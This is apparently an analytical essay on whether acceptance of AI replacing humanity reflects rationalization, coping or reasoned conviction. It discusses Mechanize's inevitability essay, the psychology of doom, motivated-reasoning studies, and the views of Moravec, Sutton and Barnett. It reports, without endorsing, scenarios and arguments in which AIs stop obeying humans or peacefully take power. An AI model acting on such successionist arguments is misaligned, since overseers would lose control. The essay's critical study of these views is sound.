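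Living comfortably under AI control would be much easier to rationalize. It would resemble the systems people already live with, and they would have years to get used to it.

### The Mechanize essay

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of the automation startup Mechanize, argue that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed", at least to a first approximation, by physical constraints and economic incentives. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water.

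Their first argument is that people discover technologies in an order they don't choose. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. When Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their society had developed separately from Spain's for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, professional armies and a tax bureaucracy.

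They then argue that attempts to stop a technology fail when the technology offers large, quick advantages that nothing else can provide. Countries could hold back nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but many built nuclear weapons, which have no substitute. Britain couldn't keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad, and the United States couldn't restrict strong encryption. They admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but think cloning would take decades or centuries to give any country an edge.

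Finally, they apply this to AI. They argue that companies will build AI that replaces workers because it will outcompete AI that helps workers. For example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, whereas a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

Simultaneous inventions are good evidence that an individual inventor is replaceable, so they support the builder's excuse that someone else would do it anyway. They are much weaker evidence about what people do with an invention. Nuclear weapons are the essay's best example, but only nine countries have them, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Physics determined what people could build, but treaties, fear and luck had a lot to do with how widely the weapons spread and whether anyone used them.

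In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects what he calls total technological determinism and thinks people can influence which technologies arrive first. He summarizes Mechanize's message as you can't beat them, so you might as well join them. He opens with a line he attributes to Albert Camus, that people who lack courage "will always find a philosophy to justify it". He is accusing Mechanize's founders of rationalization, and he would need evidence about them to support that.

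Barnett and colleagues devote a separate section to why full automation is desirable, rather than arguing that it is good because it is inevitable. They say there that a reader could accept its inevitability and still want to delay it. Their reasons against delay are material abundance, cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today, less pain, and greater joy. These would be good reasons even if automation were avoidable. They say that the benefits will probably far exceed the costs, but don't list the costs.

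Inevitability still matters to the essay's argument because ruling out an alternative can give a reader reason to speed up automation, though not to be pleased about it. Suppose she rates a future in which AI only helps workers at 100, full automation soon at 70, and full automation later at 60. If she believes the first future is impossible, she should want automation soon, since 70 is better than 60, but she should also regret losing the future she rated at 100.

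The essay concludes that little can stop full automation and that "we should be glad". A reader who accepts that "sooner is better than later" has reason to be glad only if she also compares automation with a future in which people are still needed, and the essay has already told her to stop thinking about that future. She could easily move from the first view to the second without noticing. Kay and colleagues' experiments suggest that people do this, though they don't show that the founders did.

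The essay's last line invites software engineers to apply for jobs. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil would profit if readers agreed with them. An essay meant to recruit people might leave out the downsides whether or not its writers had deceived themselves.

The essay also doesn't defend AI replacement. The benefits it lists go to living humans, who get cures and better moods. Critics worry that full automation would lead to AI replacement anyway. *water above the ocean*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that if governments no longer depend on their citizens' work, citizens have to rely on their rulers' kindness.

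That writer is also a technological determinist, and says, "My technodeterminism is exactly why I'm concerned about the impact of AI." The writer's determinism differs from Mechanize's, but it shows that a person can think technology largely determines the future without welcoming the result. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has a similar attitude. His *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) describes the path to powerful AI as laid out ahead of us, but calls what is happening inside today's systems "inherently very scary". He is afraid even though he has a large stake in AI and presumably feels the pull of the winning side that Jan Kulveit describes.

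In a discussion on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit and a commenter disagreed about whether Mechanize's founders had talked themselves into their view. The commenter said the founders had held similar views well before they started the company, so a wish to justify their work there couldn't explain those views. Kulveit replied by citing a comment Matthew Barnett had written about two years earlier. As Kulveit reads it, Barnett expected much the same future then but had a quite different attitude to it and to what people should do about it.

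If Kulveit is right, Barnett's values changed while his forecast stayed roughly the same. The theory that people come to approve of an outcome as it seems more likely doesn't easily explain this, though it could if Barnett became more certain of the same forecast. He may also have changed his mind because he had started a company, or because of the ethical arguments he has made about the moral worth of AIs.

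## Acceptance as a way of coping with expected doom

People with no stake in AI can dread it as much as anyone. Suppose Nadia, a schoolteacher, thinks there is an 80% chance that AI will kill everyone within her daughter's lifetime. She has no work on AI to justify, but she has a strong motive to feel less frightened. According to the coping account, people like Nadia accept AI replacing humanity because doing so makes their forecast easier to bear.

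### Changing the world or changing oneself

In 1984 the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman distinguished two ways of coping with stress. In problem-focused coping, a person tries to change the situation causing the stress, while in emotion-focused coping she tries to change how she feels about it. Someone who finds a lump can do both, by seeing a doctor and by going for long walks to calm herself while she waits for the results.

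Lumen Learning's *Regulating Stress* explains that people rely more on emotion-focused coping when they believe they are powerless. Its example is bereavement, since a mourner cannot bring the dead person back. In *Dynamics of a Stressful Encounter*, Folkman, Lazarus and colleagues (1986) found that how adults coped with stressful events in their daily lives varied with what was at stake and what options they had. A person might therefore fight hard to keep her school open but make peace with the end of the world.

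Some ways of coping with expected doom might change what a person values. In *Changing the World and Changing the Self*, Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder (1982) call attempts to make the world fit one's wishes primary control, and attempts to make oneself fit the world secondary control. They argue that people who seem to have given up are often still trying to feel in control, but by changing themselves. They expect this especially when someone has long failed to get something very important, or thinks she never will.

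Nadia could get a sense of control by expecting the worst, so that nothing disappoints her. She could identify with something more powerful than herself and share in its victories, as millions of Americans did when their hockey team won Olympic gold in 1980. Or she could look for meaning in what is happening that helps her accept it.

The search for meaning is the most likely of these to change her values. Rothbaum and colleagues cite a study in which men whose draft numbers made military service likely were more inclined to belittle the jobs, studies and travel they would miss. In another study, 29 people paralysed in accidents had all asked "Why me?", and all but one had found an answer. A common answer was that some good had come of the accident, such as learning about other people.

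Nadia may cope as the drafted men did, by thinking less of humanity's future without thinking any better of AI, or as the accident victims did, by looking for something good in replacement itself. But these people still had lives ahead of them. A paralysed man can learn to live well in a wheelchair, and believing that he can may help him do it, but Nadia can't adapt to being dead.

Rothbaum and colleagues say the experimental evidence that people gain control by identifying with someone powerful is mostly indirect. They also can't tell how much people who find meaning in misfortune wanted the meaning itself and how much they just wanted to feel better.

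### From dread to a kinder description

Nadia would probably start by trying to change the situation. She writes to her representative and joins a protest, but AI companies carry on as before. After a year of this she is exhausted and begins to work on her feelings instead.

The easiest way to cope is to stop thinking about AI. *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, a dialogue from around the end of 2023, describes how common this is. The speakers are Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety, and Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Meindertsma says many people tell him openly that they don't want to look into the subject because it sounds too bad to think about. Avoidance should be easier for Nadia than for an engineer at an AI company, because her colleagues rarely mention AI risk.

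If she can't avoid the subject, she may become resigned, though she still thinks the outcome is dreadful. She decides that no protest will work, stops going to them, and tries to enjoy the years she has left.

She might then begin to describe the outcome more favorably, telling herself that the AIs will be wiser than we were and that people were ruining the planet anyway. Her view of whether replacement would be bad changes only at this step. Many people would never reach it, because distraction or resignation would already have made their dread bearable.

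Resignation could create a new need for comfort, though. Once Nadia has stopped fighting for her daughter's future, she may feel guilty for abandoning her. Believing that AIs would make better use of the future would ease that guilt. This is speculative, but it would help explain why someone who has already stopped fighting would go on to approve of AI replacing humanity.

Feeling powerless can also lead people to doubt the danger. Meindertsma thinks powerlessness is one of the reasons people find AI risk hard to take in, and that they more easily accept that the danger is real when they hear of something they can do about it, such as campaigning for a pause. When Ivanov told his mother about the risks, she said she wanted to believe he was wrong. Nadia could likewise persuade herself that the chance of catastrophe is 5%, which would relieve most of her dread without changing her values.

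### The comparison with death

Readers of Jan Kulveit's essay on successionism argued about whether accepting something terrible is a distortion, using death as their example. One wrote that people cope with death by deciding it is pointless to fight, by avoiding the subject, or by calling death natural or meaningful. The reader borrowed a joke from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, that if somebody hit you on the head with a baseball bat every week, you would eventually say it built character. The reader considered all three responses comforting stories that people may also tell themselves about AI. The reader thought it more honest to admit that a catastrophe is likely but not guaranteed, then ask what would improve the odds.

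Another reader replied that accepting death wasn't much comfort. Death is almost certain, so accepting it is accurate, and there are better things to do with one's life than think about it. Forcing oneself to believe in an afterlife would distort reality far more, and for most people, so would counting on life-extending technology to arrive in time.

The second reader is right that expecting to die isn't distorted thinking. But the first reader also objected to the idea that effort is pointless, and that idea doesn't follow from a grim forecast. The value of an effort depends on how much it changes the odds, so cutting the risk of extinction from 95% to 94% saves as many lives on average as cutting it from 6% to 5%.

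Nadia could therefore be right that replacement is 80% likely but wrong that protesting is useless. Even if she is right about both, she may have no reason to think replacement would be good, just as a man with terminal cancer can accept his prognosis and still think cancer is bad.

The comparison with death also makes acceptance look better supported than it is. Everyone born before about 1900 has died, which is excellent evidence that we will too. There have been no previous AI takeovers, so we have no similar evidence that one will happen.

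A third reader suggested that a very high estimate of doom may itself be comforting. If you already think the world is almost certainly lost, more bad news hardly hurts, and you needn't worry that your own failings will decide whether humanity survives. If this is how some people arrive at a 95% chance of doom, their resignation is a rationalization even though they never come to approve of the outcome.

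### Living on in the machines

Psychologists use the term "symbolic immortality" for living on through one's children, work or country. AIs might survive human extinction and would then be our only heirs. Someone who expects extinction and wants something of humanity to last therefore has a motive to think well of AIs. An AI company researcher seemed to take this kind of comfort when telling Sigal Samuel that the human spirit would live on in systems trained on human text.

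It is much less clear what AIs would carry on. An AI could know every love letter anyone has ever digitised without loving anybody or wanting to keep the letters. The thought can console Nadia only if she believes that the AIs would care about at least some of what we cared about. But a common reason for expecting AI to kill everyone is that it won't share human values. The more Nadia's dread rests on that argument, the less comfort she can honestly take in the idea of AIs succeeding us.

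Symbolic immortality is an important idea in terror management theory. *Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) summarises the theory as saying that knowing we will die causes discomfort, which people relieve by creating cultural values that give them a purpose beyond survival. The theory predicts that reminding people of death will make them hold on to those values more tightly.

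Even if the theory is true, it doesn't clearly predict that frightened people will approve of AI replacement. Most people's values centre on other people, so thinking about extinction should make them more hostile to AI successors. It would increase approval only among those who already admired AI or saw it as the next stage of progress. In a 2013 experiment by Farias and colleagues, nonreligious people expressed a stronger belief in science after thinking about death, which hints at how this effect might work.

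The theory's central effect may not exist, however. In 1994 Greenberg and colleagues reported that Americans who had reflected on their own deaths more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff report that 21 American laboratories tried to replicate this result with over 2,200 participants. About half of the laboratories followed a procedure the organisers had developed with advice from original authors, and the rest designed their own from the published article. Neither group found the effect.

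Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues found in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science* that thinking about death strengthened the preference by an average of 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17). At that size, a randomly chosen person who had thought about death would have a stronger preference than one who hadn't about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

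Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, who support the theory, objected that the analysis included studies with fewer people than the original plan required, which was at least 40 in each group at each laboratory. When they excluded those studies, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen and colleagues then reanalysed the data under 45 combinations of rules about whom to include, and most of their analyses favoured the conclusion that there was no effect.

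The timing may also have mattered, since the laboratories collected data between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's election, and at least one original author had said they wouldn't run the study then. One long-standing critic of terror management theory still believes in the effect because his own laboratory has found it more than a dozen times.

Rife and colleagues tested an earlier step in the theory, with 22 laboratories in 11 countries. People who wrote about their own death then produced more death-related words in a word puzzle than people who wrote about dental pain. So the writing does bring death to mind, at least briefly, but the study didn't examine whether it changes what people value.

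Years of dread might still change Nadia's values, but the failed replication leaves much less experimental reason to expect it.

### What frightened people report

Meindertsma had thought about AI safety for about seven years without feeling scared. Then he saw GPT-4 and made himself picture how things could go wrong in his own life. For about two months he cried every few days, which he compares to grieving after the diagnosis of a fatal disease. He still has to "stick [his] head in the sand" now and then to function. He has coped by campaigning and distracting himself, but he doesn't view AI replacement any more favorably than before.

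Ivanov had panic attacks after reading a conversation with Google's LaMDA model in 2022 and went on to work on AI safety. Some of his clients fear that AI will kill their children, while others fear dying young or suffering for eternity. Some are too anxious to work, which makes them more anxious. He doesn't mention anyone who found relief by deciding that replacement would be good.

He warns that his sample is small and biased. He also suspects that depression and expecting doom each make the other more likely. Another problem is that therapists mostly see people who are coping badly. If Nadia had made peace with AI replacement and was sleeping well, she would have little reason to see a therapist.

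Meindertsma thinks some people cope by saying they like the outcome. His examples include Richard Sutton, who builds AI and doesn't seem to be in despair. One of Kulveit's readers suspected that most successionists never feel the fear or sadness that their view is supposed to relieve, because they take it for granted that progress is good. They may be cheerful because the coping worked, but showing that would require evidence that they were once frightened.

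Another reader of Kulveit's essay, who doesn't work in AI, is a better match for Nadia. This reader argued that if humans can easily destroy themselves, they will probably do so before long even without powerful AI. Developing AI would then be the best way to make sure some intelligence survives in the solar system, and the AI might be kind enough to preserve us as well.

The reader claimed that, as someone who doesn't work in AI, they didn't have the temptations Kulveit describes, but dread of catastrophe is one of them. The argument doesn't require dread, though. If the only choices were a solar system with AIs and one with no intelligence at all, many people would calmly choose the AIs. If they still thought a human future would be far better, they wouldn't be approving of replacement. The argument's weak point is the premise that humans are likely to destroy themselves soon whatever happens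 with AI, which a gloomy person may accept too readily.

Climate change is a rough comparison, since many people dread it and feel unable to stop it. Ivanov says the people around him who worry about it most are often depressed. Hardly anyone seems to cope by deciding that a hotter planet would be better, although a few environmentalists say the Earth would be better off without us. People may find it easier to approve of being replaced by AI, because AI would be an intelligent successor they could admire, and climate change has no equivalent.

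### Pessimists who still call it a horror

If expecting doom reliably led people to approve of it, the most pessimistic people in AI safety should be successionists. Yudkowsky is among the best known of these pessimists. In a post usually called "Death with Dignity", published on 1 April 2022, he wrote that humanity's survival was unattainable and that people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. The post was darkly humorous and appeared on April Fools' Day, but he has expressed the same pessimism many times since.

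He proposed measuring the dignity of an action by how much it increases the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. On this measure, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. Someone who expects to fail can therefore still feel that her work is worth doing. This is a way of coping with despair, but it works only if she still thinks extinction is terrible.

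Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, also thinks building superintelligent AI would probably lead to disaster. He isn't attached to human bodies or customs. In a 2023 essay, "Cosmopolitan values don't come free", he says he would be glad to see a universe full of strange minds enjoying their lives. He objects to AI replacement because he doesn't expect AIs to care about creating such a universe unless people work out how to make them care. He could easily take comfort in worthy successors if he believed we were about to build them.

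Yudkowsky and Soares show that a person can have very little hope without coming to approve of AI replacing humanity. But they are not typical of hopeless people. Both have spent their careers warning about AI, so they would lose their friends, reputations and sense of purpose if they came to approve of replacement. They also still act as if their efforts could matter. The coping account applies best to people who think they have no influence at all, who are less likely to write books about AI.

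### Whether approval follows hope

If acceptance is a way of coping, approval of AI replacement should rise as people lose hope and fall when hope returns. Among people with the same forecast, those who feel powerless should approve more than those who think they can help. The most frightened people should change their minds the most and feel better afterwards. This role for fear distinguishes the coping account from the experiments on inevitability, in which people came to view outcomes slightly more favorably, though those outcomes had probably not terrified them.

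Suppose the United States and China signed a treaty that reliably stopped anyone from building dangerous AI. If Nadia had been resigned to replacement, she would be overjoyed. If she had come to approve of it, she might at first be a little disappointed. But if she had approved only to make her dread bearable, her approval should fade over the following months, because she would no longer have anything to dread.

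Some people would change their minds about AI for good reasons. The reader who wanted AI as insurance against human self-destruction should want it less if humanity's prospects improved, because the risk would be lower. Fading approval is therefore evidence of coping only when a person's stated reasons have nothing to do with humanity's prospects. If Nadia had said that AIs were worthier than us, for example, the treaty would give her no reason to change her mind.

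Nobody appears to have tested these predictions. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces the closest evidence, a set of interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. The interviews took place after OpenAI's August 2025 release of GPT-5, which many people found disappointing. Most of the interviewees who discussed their forecasts said they now expected dangerous AI slightly later than they had a year before. They were somewhat relieved, and the researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time". Someone who looked forward to AI replacing humanity would have been sorry about the delay. But these people were still committed to preventing a catastrophe, so the interviews can't show whether approval of replacement fades.

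A proper test would follow the same people for several years, asking them how likely they think replacement is, how bad it would be, how much they can do about it and how frightened they are. It would have to include people who have stopped worrying about AI. They would be hard to recruit, because many will have left the organisations and online forums where researchers would look for them.

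## How to tell a rationalization from a conviction based on reasons

Suppose a survey found that 17% of staff at AI laboratories accept AI replacing humanity, compared with 4% of similar graduates who work elsewhere. This gap could exist even if nobody had changed their mind. Critics would probably conclude that building AI had changed the staff's views, and they might be right, but the survey alone wouldn't show it.

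In a hypothetical group of 10,000 graduates, 500 already accept AI replacing humanity. A fifth of those 500 (100) join AI laboratories, as do a twentieth of the other 9,500 (475). Of the laboratories' 575 new staff, 17% therefore accept replacement, compared with 4% (400) of the 9,425 graduates who went elsewhere. The rates differ only because graduates who already accepted replacement were more likely to join.

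Shared information could also produce the gap. Laboratory staff use new systems before other people do and hear more arguments about digital minds. If those arguments are good, they would also persuade a nurse who heard them and had no stake in AI.

### Why different starting beliefs look like bias

Researchers often test for motivated reasoning by showing people studies that use identical methods but reach different conclusions, or identical policies that different parties have endorsed. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue that these designs often fail to isolate the motive, because changing the conclusion or the endorsement also changes other things that affect people's reasoning.

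The main difficulty is that people's existing beliefs can reasonably affect how much they trust new evidence. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that future AIs will be conscious, while a nurse puts it at 10%. Both read a study concluding that AIs won't be conscious. Before seeing the conclusion, each thought the study was equally likely to be sound or worthless. A sound study would have a 90% chance of being right, and a worthless one would be no better than a coin toss. If both follow the rules of probability exactly, the engineer should now think there is a 26% chance that the study is sound, and the nurse 62%. The engineer has treated the evidence as fairly as the nurse has, even though she seems to be dismissing bad news.

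We can't prove that the engineer is biased without knowing how far she should have changed her mind. Lilley and Wheaton (2024) call this a key difficulty, since it can be rational to discard information that is far from what one already believed.

In *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, the political scientist Andrew Little (2021) models people who want to be accurate but also want to reach a particular conclusion. In the model, every such person has a possible unbiased counterpart with different starting beliefs who would respond to any new information in exactly the same way. If the model is right, watching how builders and outsiders respond to news about AI can't reveal which of them are biased. A builder also can't clear herself by showing that her responses fit the rules of probability, because a biased person's could fit them too.

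The economist Michael Thaler found a way around the problem by giving people messages from which an unbiased person would learn nothing. In his experiment (*The Fake News Effect*, 2020), about 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on topics such as crime and climate change. For each question, they gave the number that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message saying that the answer was higher or lower than their number. The message came from a source that was either always right or always wrong, and they had to judge how likely it was to have come from the accurate one.

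Someone who thinks the answer is equally likely to be higher or lower should trust a message saying it is higher as much as one saying it is lower. But people thought that messages favouring their party's position were 9 percentage points more likely to be accurate than messages against it. The difference was statistically significant on eight of the nine political topics. On neutral topics, trust fell between these two levels. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and found the same pattern.

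Researchers could use this method on builders by asking, for example, what percentage of consciousness scientists think a computer could be conscious. If builders trusted "higher" more than "lower", they would probably be hoping for a high figure. But the method needs a factual question with a numerical answer, and whether AI replacement would be bad isn't one. The method could show that builders hope AIs will be conscious, but not that this hope led any of them to accept replacement.

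Another method is to change the order in which people learn things. An unbiased person should end up with the same beliefs whatever order the information comes in. Little and Nunnari (2025) used this principle in two experiments on American ballot propositions, reported in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* In the first, people learned which party's politicians supported a proposition either before or after reading reasons for or against it. The endorsements influenced them strongly, but the order made no difference.

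In the second experiment, people had to argue for or against a proposition. Some learned their side only after reading the information. In that group, those arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those arguing against. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may produce more motivated reasoning than party loyalty does. If the same is true of AI, a spokesperson who defends the company every week should be more biased than an engineer who just feels loyal to it.

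A laboratory could use this design when hiring. It could ask successful candidates to read essays for and against AI replacement, with half the candidates reading them before hearing that they had the job and half afterwards. If those who already knew were more favourable to replacement, the offer had probably biased their reading. The difference might be small, though, because candidates who are still waiting also hope to work there.

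### A study that could separate the explanations

The most useful study would survey the same people before a laboratory hires them, while they work there and after they leave. It would also follow applicants who were narrowly rejected. Those applicants would probably have started with similar views to the people who were hired, so later differences are likely to come from the job.

| Explanation | After hiring | Among rejected applicants | After leaving |
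|---|---|---|---|
| The job gives people a motive | Acceptance rises | It stays the same | It falls |
| The job gives people information | Acceptance rises | It rises if they learn the same things | It stays high |
| Selection | Acceptance was already high and doesn't change | It is equally high | It stays high |

To separate motive from information, the researchers would have to give some rejected applicants the same information that staff receive. This would be hard because laboratories keep their newest systems secret. An easier comparison would be with university researchers who know the field well and own no shares.

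Evidence from people who leave their jobs would be difficult to interpret. Some would leave because they had stopped believing in the work, so their change of mind would have caused the loss of their stake. Others would still have a stake, because they would keep their shares and their pride in what they had built. The best evidence would come from people who lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to their views, such as the closure of an office.

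If the job raised acceptance from 5% to 10%, the study would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking people to rate several kinds of AI replacement on a scale would reduce that number. Nobody seems to have published a study like this.

Even a perfect study would provide little evidence about Ines. If the job had raised acceptance of replacement from 5% to 10%, half the staff who accepted it would have done so anyway, and she could be one of them.

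### Six tests for one person

**Did the belief come before the stake?** If Ines wrote in favour of digital successors before she had any connection with AI, her job can't have produced the belief. Dated writing is much better evidence of this than her memory, because people easily convince themselves that they always thought what they think now.

A person who accepted AI replacing humanity before she worked in AI may still have had a motive to believe it. A student who dreams of building the first thinking machine already has an identity to protect. An early belief may also have started from a different motive, such as wanting to shock her parents, and her job may have sustained it since. Coming to the belief after taking the job does not prove that she is rationalizing, because she may have learned something at work.

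**Would the person still believe it without the stake?** Suppose Ines's company fails, her shares become worthless and she retrains as a teacher. If she comes to find AI replacement horrifying within a year or two, without having heard any new arguments, her acceptance of it probably depended on her stake. If her view stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the money.

Her acceptance of replacement might still depend on her pride. She can't undo fifteen years of work by changing jobs, and if she has defended replacement in public, she would be embarrassed to take it back. For someone like Nadia, the equivalent test is whether she still accepts replacement once she has hope again.

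**Does the person apply the principle to other cases?** Ruth accepts AI replacement because she thinks a mind's moral worth doesn't depend on what it is made of, so she should have no objection in principle to wise and happy aliens replacing us. A harder case is a cleverer and happier nation gradually replacing her own, until nobody spoke her language or remembered her country's songs. If she welcomes AIs but is appalled by the aliens and the foreigners, and can't name a difference that matters, her principle probably isn't why she accepts AI replacement.

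Someone who would accept replacement by AIs but not by aliens may have a reason for treating them differently. AIs learn from human writing, so she might think of them as something like our children, which the aliens wouldn't be. She might also be imagining a peaceful handover to AIs but an alien invasion. The questioner should make the cases as similar as possible, then see whether her answer changes. Passing this test proves less than failing it, because it is easy to be generous to imaginary aliens.

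**Does the person scrutinize both sides equally?** We could show Ines two equally weak arguments, one for AI replacement and one against it, and see whether she finds the flaws in both. Rationalizers tend to check only the argument they dislike. The problem of starting beliefs comes up again here, because people who have good reasons for their view tend to do the same. A chemist, for example, examines a claim of cold fusion more closely than a report that water boils.

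In a better version, we first ask Ines how much she would change her mind if a careful study found that AIs were unlikely to be conscious. Some months later, we show her such a study. Her starting beliefs should have influenced both answers, so they can't easily explain a difference between them. According to Little and Nunnari, Lilley and Wheaton compared people's responses to hypothetical and real information in this way and found that people changed their minds less when the information was real, particularly when it was unfavourable.

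Cleverness alone isn't a reason to suspect builders of rationalizing. Critics sometimes suggest that it makes them good at it. Kulveit, for example, describes the Mechanize founders' essay as what happens when smart people do evil things and their minds produce smart justifications. *Bayesian or biased?*, a study of political beliefs, provides some evidence against the critics' view. It compared how people changed their minds with how an unbiased reasoner would, and found little sign that analytic thinking made political bias worse. Better analytic thinkers ended up closer to the unbiased answer, though builders may differ from voters.

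**Does the belief make the person's life harder?** People usually rationalize towards beliefs that make their lives easier. If someone loses friends or a promotion because they accept AI replacement, convenience is less likely to explain why they believe it.

A successionist who gives up money for her view might still be gaining something else, such as admiration from other successionists. Sacrificing something for a belief can also create a motive to keep believing it. Charles Laughead, who lost his job for promoting the flying saucer prophecy, said he couldn't afford to doubt it. The AI builders known to have given up money over AI, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, did so because they opposed what their companies were doing, so they aren't examples of people making sacrifices for successionism.

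**Does the view change when the expected AI changes?** Suppose Ines says she accepts replacement because AIs will be happier than we are. We ask her to imagine that the systems likely to replace us feel nothing, or want only to cover the galaxy in solar panels. If her view depends on the happiness of AIs, she should object to being replaced by these systems. If she says replacement would still be fine because the AIs would be more intelligent, and then gives a third reason when we question that one, she probably doesn't hold her view for the reasons she states.

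She might instead have held two good reasons all along, or she might not believe that such AIs are likely. A polite person might also agree that she would be horrified just to end the conversation. Her answer is most useful when she has said in advance which reason matters most to her.

This last test is probably the best of the six for judging acceptance of AI replacing humanity. It checks whether the stated reason supports the belief now, whereas the dates can only show how the belief began. It also doesn't require anyone to lose a job.

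### Combining the evidence

We can combine the results of several tests with Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose we begin by thinking that Ines is equally likely to be rationalizing or to have reached her view by reasoning, so the odds of rationalization are 1 to 1. We then learn three things about her:

| Evidence | Chance if she rationalized | Chance if she reasoned | Odds of rationalization afterwards | Probability afterwards |
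|---|---|---|---|---|
| She held the belief before she had a stake | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| She did something costly because of it | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| She didn't respond to a strong objection | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 to 9 | 18% |

Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of rationalization by its chance if she rationalized divided by its chance if she reasoned. The early belief and the costly action are each three times as likely if she reasoned, so each cuts the odds to a third. Ignoring the objection is twice as likely if she rationalized, so it doubles them. The final odds are 2 to 9, a probability of 2/11, or about 18%.

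The result depends heavily on the starting odds. A critic who began with an 80% suspicion of Ines would follow the same steps and end at 47%. The critic and a neutral observer would still disagree after seeing the same evidence, although both had treated it fairly.

The calculation also assumes, probably wrongly, that the tests are independent: once we know whether Ines rationalized, we can't use the result of one test to predict the others. If she is stubborn and likes unpopular ideas, her temperament might lead her to adopt the belief early, lose a promotion over it and shrug off objections. Counting both her early belief and her lost promotion would then partly count the same evidence twice. In the extreme case, where the lost promotion added no information beyond her early belief, the odds would be 2 to 3 and the probability 40%.

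Ignoring an objection can be weaker evidence of rationalization when someone has held a belief for a long time. If Ines has held her view for twenty years, she may have answered the objection many times and be bored with it. A newcomer who ignores it is more likely to be avoiding it.

The example assumes that a belief comes from either rationalization or reasoning, but most people's beliefs probably come partly from both. An 18% probability should therefore make us doubt that motive is the main explanation, but motive may still have made her more confident than she should be.

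### Hans Moravec and Richard Sutton

Hans Moravec had been building robots since the 1970s when he published *Mind Children* in 1988, so the book's date isn't evidence that he accepted AI replacement before he had a stake in AI. But his stake was modest by current standards. He was an academic whose robots could barely cross a room, so his work was unlikely to make him rich or make him feel guilty about extinction. If a motive influenced him, it was more likely pride in his field than money or guilt.

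Moravec called the machines our children, suggesting that they would inherit something from us, and he also hoped that people could move their own minds into machines. His reasons might therefore not apply to an AI that inherited nothing worth having. Asking him about such an AI would have been useful, but he did specify what he wanted from a successor, which is slight evidence that he was reasoning about it.

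Richard Sutton has worked since about 1980 on reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards. In a 2015 talk, he asked whether, if everything failed and AI killed us all, it would be so bad that humans were not the final form of intelligent life. He joined DeepMind two years later and had left by July 2023, when he said that "we should not resist succession".

Sutton therefore expressed much the same attitude before and after he worked for DeepMind, which makes it unlikely that his job there produced his view or was needed to sustain it. But he had spent 35 years on reinforcement learning by 2015 and kept working on it after he left, so his record doesn't show what he would think without a career in AI to be proud of.

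In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton said that whether to be proud of digital successors or horrified by them felt to him like a choice. His remark is weak evidence of rationalization. People convinced by an argument don't usually feel free to choose the opposite conclusion, but he may have meant only that we can choose how to feel about something he considers inevitable. In the same interview, he argued that language models don't have real goals. A good way to apply the sixth test would be to ask him whether he would mind if those models replaced us.

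### Matthew Barnett before and after Mechanize

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize in April 2025, has left a much fuller record than Moravec or Sutton. He approves of some forms of AI replacement. In a discussion on Kulveit's page, he said it would be morally bad for AIs to take power by force, but probably good, or at least neutral, if humans willingly handed it to them through legal and economic processes.

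Barnett denies that money explains his views. He says he developed his core views on AI risk before he was in a position to profit much from them. As far as he remembers, he had no intention of starting an AI company until very shortly before Mechanize.

His dated posts support him. On 30 December 2023, he argued in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* that aligning AIs is a different goal from developing AI ethically, since people could use aligned AIs to satisfy their own preferences and still cause vast suffering. In February 2024, he argued in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* that some plausible versions of utilitarianism favour speeding up AI, because a huge population of AIs could be better than a small human one. He wrote more about this that April in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. Later the same month, he said that AIs which don't share human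 preferences have moral value comparable to ours, and that he was happy to grant them some control of the future.

As evidence on the other side, Kulveit cites a comment Barnett wrote in 2023. It describes people retiring as AIs take over the work, then handing over power. The AIs obey at first but stop as their values drift, and humans end up disempowered or extinct. Barnett called this somewhat likely and "very bad", and wasn't sure what to do about it. In 2025, he and his co-founders wrote that full automation was inevitable and that we should be glad.

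Barnett replied that he had chosen his words poorly, and that he had objected then, as now, mainly to AIs seizing power violently or unlawfully. He quoted another of his 2023 comments, which said a peaceful AI takeover would be good. This is strong evidence that he already accepted one kind of replacement. It doesn't entirely explain the first comment, though, because the humans in that comment's scenario hand over power without a fight, and he doesn't mention violence even at the end.

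Kulveit also points out that in 2023 Barnett suggested using AI to predict the bad outcome and propose ways to avoid it. Kulveit finds no trace of this idea in the 2025 essay. Barnett approved of peaceful replacement before he founded his automation company, but some of his confidence that nobody can change course may have come later, and that confidence would be the most convenient view for someone in his position.

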